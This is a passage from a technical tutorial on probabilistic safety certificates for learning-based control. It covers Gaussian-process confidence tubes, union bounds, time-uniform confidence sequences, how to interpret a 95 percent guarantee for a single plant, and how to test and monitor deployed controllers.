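Splitting the model's share over the 100 steps as well would be valid, but it would raise β from 6.4 to 7.3 without adding any protection beyond what the single tube already gives.

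A longer run raises only the noise multiplier, from 4.11 for 1,000 steps to 4.61 for 10,000, while β stays at 6.4. No multiplier is large enough for an unlimited run, because independent normal disturbances will eventually include one that pushes the state out of any bounded interval. A certificate of safety for all time therefore requires the assumption that process noise is bounded or absent.

The multiplier also depends on the distribution of the noise. If the engineer knows only that the disturbances are sub-Gaussian with constant s, the multiplier for 100 steps rises from 3.54 to 4.13. If only their variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a multiplier of 50. If the disturbances can't exceed a known limit, none of the budget has to be set aside for them, and the whole 0.05 can go to the model.

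### Several state components

If the state has d components, each with its own tube, the tubes must share the model's budget, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(d/δ) in the formula for β. The noise budget must cover d disturbances per step.

With the same norm, gain and noise in each component, two components raise β from 6.4 to 6.5 and the noise multiplier from 3.54 to 3.72. Twelve components, as in a standard model of a quadrotor, give 6.9 and 4.15. These increases are small, but without them, twelve tubes that each hold with probability 95 percent are only guaranteed to hold together with probability 40 percent.

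### States that the plant selects

Counting the model's failure probability only once for a whole trajectory requires a uniform tube, one that contains f at all states simultaneously with the stated probability. Even if f is a draw from the prior, the plant's motion depends on f and can lead it to the states where a pointwise tube fails.

A motor pushes a trolley along a rail with unknown friction. At each position, the friction has a 2.5 percent probability of exceeding the upper edge of its pointwise 95 percent band. The engineer sets the motor force just high enough to overcome friction at that upper edge. If the rail has 20 stretches with independent friction errors, the trolley reaches the far end with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, it always stops at a position where the friction is above the band. The band's stated probability therefore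 applies to any position picked in advance, but not to the position where the trolley stops.

The controller can also select states on the basis of the data. Suppose it chooses the setting with the highest estimated performance from 20 that are in fact equally good. If the estimates have independent normal errors, the chosen setting is likely to have a large positive error, and its pointwise 95 percent interval misses the truth in 40 percent of data sets. A pointwise Bayesian bound remains valid under this kind of selection, because the posterior is already conditional on the readings, but not when f itself determines the selection. A pointwise frequentist bound does not remain valid in either case.

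GP-UCB relies on this at the inputs it tries, and a controller can do the same if it measures the plant's state exactly and updates the model after every step. The data then already include the transition that led to the current state, so that state is a known input when the controller evaluates the posterior there. If the controller needs the bound only at the current state, a normal multiplier of 3.48 covers 100 steps at a total model budget of 0.05, compared with 4.45 for a frozen tube on a grid of 1,000 points. This requires a correct prior and noise model, and a safe input at each state the plant reaches. A planner that looks several steps ahead loses this advantage because its future states depend on values of f that it hasn't observed yet.

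### Updating the model during the run

Planners that update their model need uniform tubes, and each update produces a new tube that could fail. Srinivas and colleagues spread the budget over the rounds by giving round t the share

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. Another option is to fix the number of rounds in advance and give each round an equal share. For a Bayesian tube on 1,000 grid points with δ = 0.05, the multipliers are as follows.

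| Round t | Shares falling with t² | Equal shares over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | not covered |

For a run of known length, equal shares give a smaller multiplier from round 8 on. Updating less often reduces the multiplier further. An engineer who uses five tubes in the run, one for every 20 steps, needs a multiplier of 4.8.

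Successive tubes, such as those after 100 and 101 readings, are nearly identical and tend to fail together. Neither scheme accounts for this, so the union bound counts the same failure many times.

### Bounds that hold at all times together

A time-uniform bound avoids the repeated charge. In statistics, a sequence of intervals with this property is a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 and define it by

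P(the interval contains the target at every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of the words "for all t" as the key difference between a confidence sequence and an ordinary interval. In a confidence sequence the words are inside the probability, so the 95 percent applies to all t jointly, whereas in an ordinary guarantee they are outside and it applies to each t separately. Someone judging a certificate should check whether "for all" is inside the probability for both times and states.

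The self-normalised bound is already time-uniform, and a small addition to its earlier proof shows why. That proof averaged the quantity L(g) over random functions g and obtained

M_t = exp(S_t²/2R²) / √det(I + K_t/λ),

where S_t is the size of the noise after t readings and K_t the kernel matrix of those readings. Before any data, M_0 = 1. Each reading multiplies L(g) by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1, so the expected next value of M_t is never above its current value. A nonnegative process with this property is a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits how high it can ever climb:

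P(M_t ≥ 1/δ at some t) ≤ δ.

To prove this, let M_t be the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't go into debt, and plays a game in which no round is favourable on average. The gambler quits once the fortune reaches 1/δ euros. Quitting can't make such a game profitable on average, so the mean fortune after any number of rounds is at most 1. The mean is also at least 1/δ times the probability of having reached 1/δ, because a gambler who has reached that level still holds at least that much. That probability is therefore at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20.

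Taking logarithms as before gives the same multiplier as for one fixed data set, except that γ_t, the information gain of the first t readings, replaces γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting tubes contain f at all states and for all t simultaneously. The multiplier needs no extra term to cover every sample size, so it grows during a run only because γ_t does. If 100 new transitions raise the gain from 5 to 7, β goes from 6.0 to 6.5, whereas a union bound over 100 separate frequentist tubes would give 7.4.

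Because all the tubes contain f simultaneously, their intersection does too. A controller can therefore keep the tightest limits it has found at each state, even when an update widens the tube.

### Why adaptive data and stopping do no harm

The proof allows the plant's inputs to depend on earlier readings. Given the past, x_t is a known number, and the factor for reading t has a mean of at most 1 whatever that number is.

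The engineer can also stop collecting data at any time and for any reason, because a bound that holds at all times holds at the stopping time. Howard and colleagues prove the converse, that intervals which hold with probability 1 − δ at every data-dependent stopping time must form a confidence sequence.

This also matters when an engineer records data until a controller passes its safety check and then freezes the model. The check depends on μ_N, which depends on the measurement errors, so lucky errors can end the data collection early. A frequentist bound for a sample size fixed in advance doesn't allow for this. If someone recomputes the ordinary 95 percent interval for the mean of normal readings after each of ten equal batches, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one interval misses the true mean. With unlimited batches, a miss is certain. Stopping as soon as σ_N is small enough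 is harmless if the inputs were fixed in advance, because σ_N doesn't depend on the readings. The Bayesian posterior also stays valid under any stopping rule, although a run that uses many successive Bayesian tubes still has to account for the failure probability of each one.

Results from Howard and colleagues on the simplest problem, estimating a mean, give an idea of how much time-uniformity widens an interval. One of their formulas gives a 95 percent interval of 4.0 standard errors either side after 100 readings and 4.2 after 10,000. Dividing the allowed failure probability among the readings in proportion to 1/t² gives 5.0 and 6.6. The number of standard errors grows more slowly with their formula because its proof divides time into periods of increasing length and assigns a share of the failure probability to each period instead of each reading. Another of their constructions stays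 below twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

### Versions for kernel regression

Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove that M_t is a nonnegative supermartingale for functions with infinitely many coefficients by taking a limit of the known result for finitely many. They credit the bound itself to Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. They also cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that, in general, no inequality of this kind can depend less strongly on the information gain, so a better proof is unlikely to remove γ from the multiplier.

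An engineer who takes the formula from their paper should use the theorem rather than the corollary that restates it for kernel matrices. The printed corollary puts 1/δ under a square root that should cover only the determinant, which halves the weight of ln(1/δ). In the example, this lowers β from 6.0 to 5.6, and the proof then supports a probability of only 78 percent.

*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2020) gets a narrower tube from a different supermartingale. For a candidate function f, it draws functions g from the prior and averages the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the readings under g divided by their density under f. If the noise is normal with known variance, this average is a martingale when f is the true function, even if the prior is wrong. By Ville's inequality, the average then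 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. So with probability at least 95 percent, the true function is always in the set of functions whose average is below 20.

The set says nothing about states between the measurements unless the engineer also restricts f, for instance by a norm bound. With ‖f‖ ≤ B, the algebra behind the exact bounds of Lahr and colleagues turns it into a tube with the multiplier

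β_t = √(B² + 2γ_t + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The same argument works for R-sub-Gaussian noise if λ is at least R². In the example, the multiplier falls from 6.0 to 4.5 because it is now the square root of the sum of the squares of B and the noise part, rather than their sum. At the model's share of 0.01, it falls from 6.4 to 4.8, which would reduce the room needed in the budget table from 3.05 to 2.73.

Neiswanger and Ramdas illustrate the benefit by drawing a function from one prior and fitting it with a regression that uses another. The ordinary posterior band is narrow and wrong after three observations, and still wrong after 60. Their own band is very wide at first and narrows as data accumulate. They acknowledge that it is wider than the posterior band when the prior is right.

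### How a published controller joins the claims

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that learns while it runs, and claims that the plant stays safe for the whole trajectory. The controller starts without data or a useful prior model of the plant. A known function b is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The plant stays safe if b never falls faster than a limit that tightens as b approaches zero. The paper assumes that at every state some input satisfies this condition with a margin ε.

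At each moment, the controller uses the lower edge of the tube to find inputs that certainly satisfy the condition with a margin of ε/2. If any exist, it applies the one closest to the ordinary controller's input. If none exist, it applies the input with the best upper edge for a short time Δt, then takes a measurement and updates the model.

All the probability enters through one event, that the tubes for all n components contain the true dynamics at all states, inputs and sample sizes. The multiplier is that of Chowdhury and Gopalan with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The rest of the argument is deterministic. While the controller finds a certainly safe input, the true b can't fall too fast. When it finds none, the input it tries has an upper edge at least as high as the best true value and a lower edge more than ε/2 below that value, so the tube is wide there and a measurement is informative.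 The information gain limits how many such measurements can occur, so if the plant takes them quickly enough, learning finishes before the plant reaches the boundary. The same event makes the one-step claim hold at every step, so the trajectory claim also has probability 1 − δ, without dividing δ by the number of steps.

The theorem needs two corrections before an engineer can apply it. First, the stated lower limit on Δt should be an upper limit, because the argument requires one and the paper itself explains that data must be collected frequently. Second, the multiplier is missing a division by √λ. Since the paper sets λ to the noise variance, this omission makes the tube too narrow whenever the noise has a standard deviation below 1. The theorem's safety guarantee can cover unlimited time because the plant has no process noise.

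*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* combines its per-step guarantees the other way, by assigning each step a failure probability δ_k and taking a union bound over the horizon. Its multiplier β also comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan and is already time-uniform, so splitting the failure probability across steps is unnecessary. With the example's constants, an equal split over 100 steps raises β from 6.2 to 7.2. The paper's basic statement about the tube puts "for all x" outside the probability, so the bound is pointwise, but the safety theorem assumes a tube over the whole state space.

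*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes process noise explicitly. A robot learns over many episodes of T steps, with normally distributed disturbances throughout. With probability 1 − δ, a single time-uniform tube covers the model in all episodes and all components. To account for the noise, the controller must keep the expected total cost of each episode below a limit d.

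If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the sum of the failure probabilities p_t, the same sum as in the union bound. Setting δ = 0.01 and d = 0.04 then reproduces the example's budget for one episode. The 0.01 for the model covers the whole learning process, but each new episode adds another 0.04 for the noise. If every episode used its full allowance as a 4 percent chance of failure, a robot learning for 100 episodes would have a 98 percent chance of at least one unsafe episode, even if the tube contained f throughout.

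## What the stated level says about one deployed run, and what tests can show

The 50 training readings and the tube are fixed before an engineer switches the example plant on. On the frequentist reading, nothing about the claim is random by then, because the tube either contains f at every state or it doesn't, though nobody knows which. The 95 percent describes the procedure, which produces a tube that contains f at every state for at least 95 percent of the data sets the laboratory could have recorded.

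On the Bayesian interpretation, this particular tube does have a probability of containing f, because f is still random once the readings are known. But that probability is only as reliable as the prior. In the one-number example, a reading of y = 4 gives the interval 2 ± 1.386, which has a posterior probability of 95 percent under the prior N(0, 1). A colleague who thinks the prior standard deviation should be 2 gets a posterior with mean 3.2 and standard deviation 0.89, which gives the same interval a probability of 58 percent, though both calculations are correct.

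### Whether the procedure's rate applies to a single tube

Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, rejected treating the frequentist 95 percent as the probability that a particular interval is right, although a buyer with one plant will want to read the level of its tube that way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his answer to whether a computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability: "obviously in the negative". He proposed that users act as if the interval contained the true value, knowing that they will rarely be wrong in the long run. A robust controller does this, since it prepares for every function in the tube and for none outside it.

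Morey and colleagues illustrate the danger with a lost 10-metre submersible that has a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two air bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and rescuers have to locate the hatch from where they surface. The bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time, so the interval between them contains the hatch in 50 percent of cases. But when the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5 percent of the time, and when they are more than 5 metres apart, it always does. Once the rescuers have seen the bubbles, 50 percent is no longer a sensible probability that this particular interval contains the hatch.

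The distance between the bubbles defines what statisticians call relevant subsets, cases recognisable from the data in which coverage is known to differ from the overall rate. In *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) apply the rate to a single interval on the condition that there are no relevant subsets. They call a feature of the data relevant if, whatever the true value is, coverage among data sets with that feature is always above the stated level, or always below it, by at least some fixed amount.

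Pawitan and colleagues justify the condition with bets. Suppose that the unknown θ is a whole number and that two independent readings each equal θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability. The interval from the smaller reading to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9. If the readings differ, the interval certainly contains θ, but if they coincide, the probability is only 1/3. Someone who always sells a bet on the interval at 7/9 of the payout will therefore lose money to anyone who buys only when the readings differ. If no relevant feature exists, nobody can exploit the seller like this, and they conclude that the stated level is then a reasonable degree of confidence in the observed interval.

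They prove that no relevant feature exists for a single unknown number under certain regularity conditions. The interval y ± 1.96 from the one-number example satisfies these conditions. The theorem doesn't extend to a tube around a whole function. Even for one number, it assumes that the engineer knows nothing about θ beyond the reading, whereas a frequentist certificate also relies on a norm bound. If the engineer knows that |θ| is at most 2 and the reading is 4.5, the interval runs from 2.54 to 6.46 and can't contain θ. When θ = 2, half of all misses can be detected this way, because they occur with readings above 3.96.

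An engineer should therefore look for such cases before issuing a certificate. If the whole tube lies above 2 at some state, even though the norm bound of 2 keeps f below 2, the tube or the bound is wrong. The laboratory's log may also record something that affects coverage. Suppose a loose cable spoils the readings in 4 percent of sessions, and the tube contains f in 99 percent of the other sessions but in none of the spoiled ones. The overall coverage is about 95 percent, but anyone who knows from the log whether a particular session was spoiled should not use that figure for it.

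A Bayesian tube with a credible level of 95 percent has no relevant subsets as long as the prior is a proper probability distribution. Pawitan and colleagues credit this result to Robinson (1979). Among data sets that share a given feature, the coverage averaged over functions drawn from the prior is 95 percent, because the credible level is 95 percent for each data set. The coverage therefore can't be above 95 percent for every function or below it for every function. But the result rules out only subsets defined by features of the data, and coverage can still be low for a particular function. If the true θ in the one-number example is 3, the Bayesian interval covers it in 41 percent of data sets, and the engineer can't find a feature of the reading that signals low coverage for every possible θ.

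Morey and colleagues also object that different procedures give different intervals from the same data. If two nested intervals each had a probability of exactly 50 percent, the region between them would have probability zero. This is less of a problem for certificates, which guarantee *at least* 95 percent. The multipliers 6.0 and 4.5 from the previous section can both have that guarantee for the same 50 readings, because the wider tube may have higher actual coverage.

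A buyer with one plant can therefore reasonably be 95 percent confident in a frequentist tube if the assumptions are credible and nobody can identify a feature of the data that lowers the coverage, but this is a judgement about the case that doesn't follow from the theorem.

### A thousand plants and a thousand runs

Suppose engineers certify 1,000 plants at a frequentist level of 95 percent, each from its own 50 readings. If the assumptions hold for every plant, the expected number of wrong tubes is at most 50. The plants needn't resemble one another, because the coverage guarantee holds for each f separately. Pawitan and colleagues likewise note that when different experiments produce intervals for different unknown numbers, the share of correct intervals approaches the stated level. A Bayesian level of 95 percent gives the same bound of 50 only if the 1,000 functions are like draws from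 the prior.

*Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* similarly describes reliability as the proportion of systems that meet their requirement when many of them go into service. If a buyer instead runs one plant 1,000 times, all the runs depend on the same tube, so a wrong tube puts them all at risk. The table assumes that each tube has exactly a 5 percent probability of being wrong, independently of the others.

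| | 1,000 plants, one run each | 1,000 runs of one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs that rely on a wrong tube | 50 | 50 |
| Usual outcome | between 36 and 64 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Chance that no run relies on a wrong tube | practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that every run does | practically zero | 5% |

An insurer of the 1,000 plants can plan for about 50 wrong tubes, but the owner of the single plant can't spread the risk over time.

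Some fleets belong in the right-hand column. A manufacturer might record data on one prototype and install the resulting controller in 1,000 identical units. The whole fleet then depends on one data set and one tube, so an unlucky series of measurement errors on the prototype affects every unit. A shared assumption has the same effect even if every unit has its own data. If the engineers use the same norm bound for all the plants and it is too small for that type of plant, far more than 50 tubes may be wrong.

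The 5 percent is also a share of all the data sets that engineers collect, not of the certificates they issue. Engineers issue a certificate only if the controller passes its safety check, and whether it passes depends partly on μ_N and therefore on the measurement errors. If 200 of the 1,000 plants pass, the guarantee still allows up to 50 wrong tubes, and all 50 could be among those 200. A quarter of the issued certificates would then be wrong. The Bayesian probability doesn't have this weakness, because it is conditional on the readings that led to the pass. A frequentist issuer should record how many data sets failed the check, so a buyer can see how selective the check was.

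### Why δ is not an accident rate

A plant with a wrong tube may run safely for years. Suppose the example plant's safe interval is −3 to 3, disturbances never exceed 0.5, and σ_N = 0.2 and β = 6.0 at the current state. The tube then allows a model error of up to βσ_N = 1.2. If the controller's input cancels h + μ_N exactly, the next state equals the model error plus the disturbance, which stays in the safe interval if the model error is at most 2.5. The true function can therefore be more than twice as far from μ_N as the tube allows without causing a failure at this step.

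Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 simulations point the same way. With a multiplier of 2, the tube missed the function in 27 percent of data sets, but SafeOpt made an unsafe query in only 4 percent of its runs with that multiplier. The ratio between these rates means little because the tube test had noisier readings and included long stretches without data, while SafeOpt avoids settings that it can't show to be safe and has a known slope limit as a second safeguard.

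If all the assumptions hold, δ is an upper limit on the probability of an accident, and the actual probability may be much smaller. An operator who budgets for accidents at a rate of δ may therefore set aside far too much. But if a tube is wrong, the certificate doesn't limit how often the plant fails, and every run might end in an accident.

### A guarantee in two parts

With unbounded process noise, even a plant with a correct tube can fail. The failure budget in the previous section gave 0.01 to the model and 0.04 to the disturbances during a run of 100 steps. The corresponding guarantee is:

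> With probability at least 0.99 over the training data, a run is safe with probability at least 0.96 over the process noise.

The 0.99 probability is over measurement errors that occurred once, before deployment, and have the same effect on every run, while the 0.96 probability is over the new disturbances that occur in each run.

Reliability engineers make a related distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. In the example, more training data would narrow the tube but wouldn't change the wind. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, warn that mixing the two can bias an analysis and lead people to misread its results.

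They illustrate this with a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. If strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both normal, the failure probability is 0.27 percent. But engineers estimate these means and standard deviations from limited data, so the failure probability is uncertain too. With a mean strength of 40, for example, it would be 3.2 percent. Li and colleagues describe models that keep the two uncertainties in separate layers, with an outer Bayesian probability for the parameters and an inner probability for random variation. They accept a single merged estimate when there are enough data to make the parameter uncertainty small. A frequentist certificate has a similar structure, but its outer probability is over measurement errors instead of parameters.

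Merging the two parts of the plant's guarantee gives "95 percent safe", which is true but much weaker. It would hold if every plant failed in 5 percent of its runs, if 5 percent of the plants failed in every run and the others never failed, or if one plant in ten failed in half its runs. The two-part guarantee rules out all three cases, because it allows at most 1 percent of data sets to produce a controller that fails in more than 4 percent of runs.

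The merged figure is also a poor basis for statements about several runs, because it guarantees only that all n runs are safe with probability at least 1 − 0.05n, by the union bound. If the two parts are given separately and disturbances are independent from run to run, this probability is at least 0.99 × 0.96ⁿ.

| Number of runs | From "95 percent safe" | From the two-part guarantee |
|---|---|---|
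| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 66% |
| 20 | 0% | 44% |

The two-part wording, unlike the merged figure, requires that the disturbances during the run be independent of the errors in the training data. If the laboratory recorded its transitions in a windy week and the plant runs that same week, strong gusts may both distort the tube and disturb the run. The union bound still gives 95 percent overall, but the 0.96 may not hold for the particular data set the engineer has.

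Readers often misinterpret confidence statements even when the wording is correct. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 psychology researchers and 442 psychology students to judge statements about a confidence interval. Respondents wrongly endorsed about 3.5 of the statements on average, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?*. That article uses a computed interval from 0.1 to 0.4 to explain why it is false to say that the true mean has a 95 percent chance of being inside it. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a certificate that gives only a percentage.

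A full statement for the example plant could read as follows, with s for the standard deviation of the disturbances:

> If the assumptions below hold, then with probability at least 0.99 over the errors in the 50 training measurements, any controller that our procedure certifies keeps the plant in the safe interval for a run of 100 steps with probability at least 0.96 over the disturbances in that run. We assume that the plant follows the stated equation with the stated h and an f that does not change over time, and that f has norm at most 2 under the stated kernel, which we fixed before recording any data. We also assume that the recorded training inputs are exact, and that each measurement error is sub-Gaussian with constant 1 given everything that came before it. The disturbances are assumed to be normal with standard deviation s, independent of one another and of the training errors.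 Finally, we assume that the plant starts in the safe interval and that the controller reads the state and applies its inputs exactly.

The word "any" covers data sets for which no controller passes the check. These data sets count towards the 0.99 because they can't lead to a wrong certificate.

A Bayesian version replaces the norm bound with the assumption that f is drawn from the stated Gaussian process. It also requires the measurement errors to be independent and normal, with the variance entered in the regression. The conclusion then begins, "given these 50 readings, the posterior probability is at least 0.99 that this controller keeps the plant in the safe interval". This gives a probability for the buyer's particular controller, which the frequentist conclusion can't do.

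### What different tests estimate

The probability that a test estimates depends on what its designer chooses to redraw between trials.

| Redrawn in each trial | Held fixed | What the test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One function | Coverage for that function |
| Function and training data | The prior | Coverage averaged over the prior |
| Plant, training data and disturbances | The certification procedure | Share of runs that fail across all plants |
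| Disturbances | One machine and its controller | Failure rate of that machine |

Testing whether a tube contains f requires knowing f, so the tests in the top two rows take place in simulation. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues tested such bounds by redrawing the data for fixed functions. They believed they were the first to do so, because earlier authors had usually tested only the algorithms that use the bounds. A smaller failure budget requires more trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function leaves the tube in less than 1 percent of data sets, a tester needs about 300 data sets without a miss. For a budget of 0.01 percent, the tester needs about 30,000.

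A test result applies only to the functions tested, while the theorem covers every function within the norm bound. The way the tester generates the functions can also hide failures, as the tests with a wrong length-scale showed. If the inputs don't depend on the readings, a tester can construct the function with the largest possible bias at a state x. The bias is the inner product of f with a known function, Σ w_i(x) k(·, x_i) − k(·, x), so it is largest when f is that function scaled to norm B. A test should include such functions for the states where a model error would do the most damage, such as those near the edge of the safe set.

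Drawing a new function from the prior in each trial tests the Bayesian average. A correctly programmed pointwise 95 percent band then contains the function at any given state in 95 percent of trials. Any other result points to a programming error, so the test is useful for checking the software. It can't show that the prior suits the plant, because the tester draws the functions from that same prior.

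### Three hundred runs without a failure

Repeated runs on one machine estimate how often that machine fails with that controller. They do not estimate coverage or the Bayesian average, because the function and the training data never change. If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p = 0.00994. After 300 runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit rises to 1.6 percent. This confidence is itself frequentist and refers to the series of 300 runs that could have occurred.

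For this machine, that is stronger than the certificate's 4 percent limit on failures from disturbances, and it requires no kernel, norm bound or noise constant. As few as 74 runs without a failure would support the 4 percent limit. But to get this evidence, the engineer has to expose the machine to the risk that the certificate is supposed to limit in advance. The evidence also holds only for the test conditions, so a test in summer doesn't cover a gearbox whose oil thickens in winter.

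The engineer should fix the number of runs beforehand and restart the count after any change to the controller. Even then, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent, and the engineer responds to failures with changes that don't affect that rate. Each new series of 300 runs has a 4.9 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten series passes is about 40 percent. The test report should therefore list the failed series too.

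How much the engineer can learn about the tube from 300 safe runs depends on how often a wrong tube would cause an accident. If it caused one in 5 percent of runs, 300 safe runs would be almost impossible, so the engineer can rule out such a tube. But the chance of 300 safe runs would still be 74 percent with a wrong tube that caused an accident in one run in 1,000, so the result would hardly help the engineer distinguish it from a correct one.

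A manufacturer can also run 300 different plants once each, with every controller learned from its own plant's data. If no run fails, the failure rate across plants and disturbances together is below 1 percent, again with 95 percent confidence. This tests the merged figure, but it can't show whether the remaining failures would be spread evenly across plants or concentrated in a few that fail every time. To find that out, the manufacturer has to run at least some of the plants repeatedly.

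### Monitoring the prediction errors

A plant in operation provides more information than whether it stayed safe. If the controller measures the state exactly, it can compute the prediction error after every step:

r_t = x_{t+1} − h(x_t, u_t) − μ_N(x_t) = f(x_t) − μ_N(x_t) + w_t.

If the disturbances never exceed w̄ and the tube contains f, then |r_t| is at most βσ_N(x_t) + w̄. A single larger error refutes the certificate, but the engineer still has to find out why. The training data may have been among the few draws for which the tube misses f, the kernel or the norm bound may be wrong, a gust may have exceeded w̄, or a bearing may have worn and changed f. Runs with such an error form a simple relevant subset, because at least one part of the certificate is false in each of them. The 95 percent no longer applies to these runs, so the plant should switch to its backup controller if it has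 one.

Unbounded noise makes the verdict less clear. With normal disturbances and the earlier limit of 3.54 standard deviations, a monitor would give a false alarm in up to 4 percent of 100-step runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 such runs to 1 percent, the engineer has to raise the limit to 5.33 standard deviations.

Noisy sensors cause false alarms too. In the optimisation problem that Fiedler and colleagues studied in 2024, a setting whose true performance is just above the safety threshold can still give a reading below it. An operator who sees only the reading might trigger an emergency stop. For the LoSBO method, which relies on a slope limit and a noise limit, the researchers suggest doubling the noise limit when such stops are a concern. The algorithm then explores more cautiously, keeping further from the threshold.

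A monitor can also miss a real error. At a state where σ_N = 0.2 and β = 6.4, the tube allows an error of up to 1.28. If the disturbances have standard deviation 0.5, then with the limit of 3.54 standard deviations, the monitor raises an alarm when |r_t| exceeds 1.28 + 3.54 × 0.5 = 3.05. If f is actually 1.5 away from μ_N, it lies outside the tube, but each visit to the state triggers an alarm with a probability of only about 0.1 percent. An even chance of at least one alarm would require roughly 700 visits.

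Averaging works better because the mean of 100 prediction errors at that state has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a true error of 1.5 lies more than four standard deviations above the permitted 1.28. An engineer who checks the average after every visit needs a time-uniform bound, such as that of Howard and colleagues. After 100 readings, that bound puts the limit 4.0 standard errors above 1.28, at 1.48. If the true error is 1.5, the average exceeds this limit a little more than half the time.

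A long period without alarms can't confirm that the tube contains f at every state, as it must, because the monitor, however sensitive, checks only the states the plant visits. A controller that keeps a motor at low speed can produce a million small prediction errors without testing the friction curve at high speed. The motor may first reach high speed in an emergency, when the tube's accuracy matters most.
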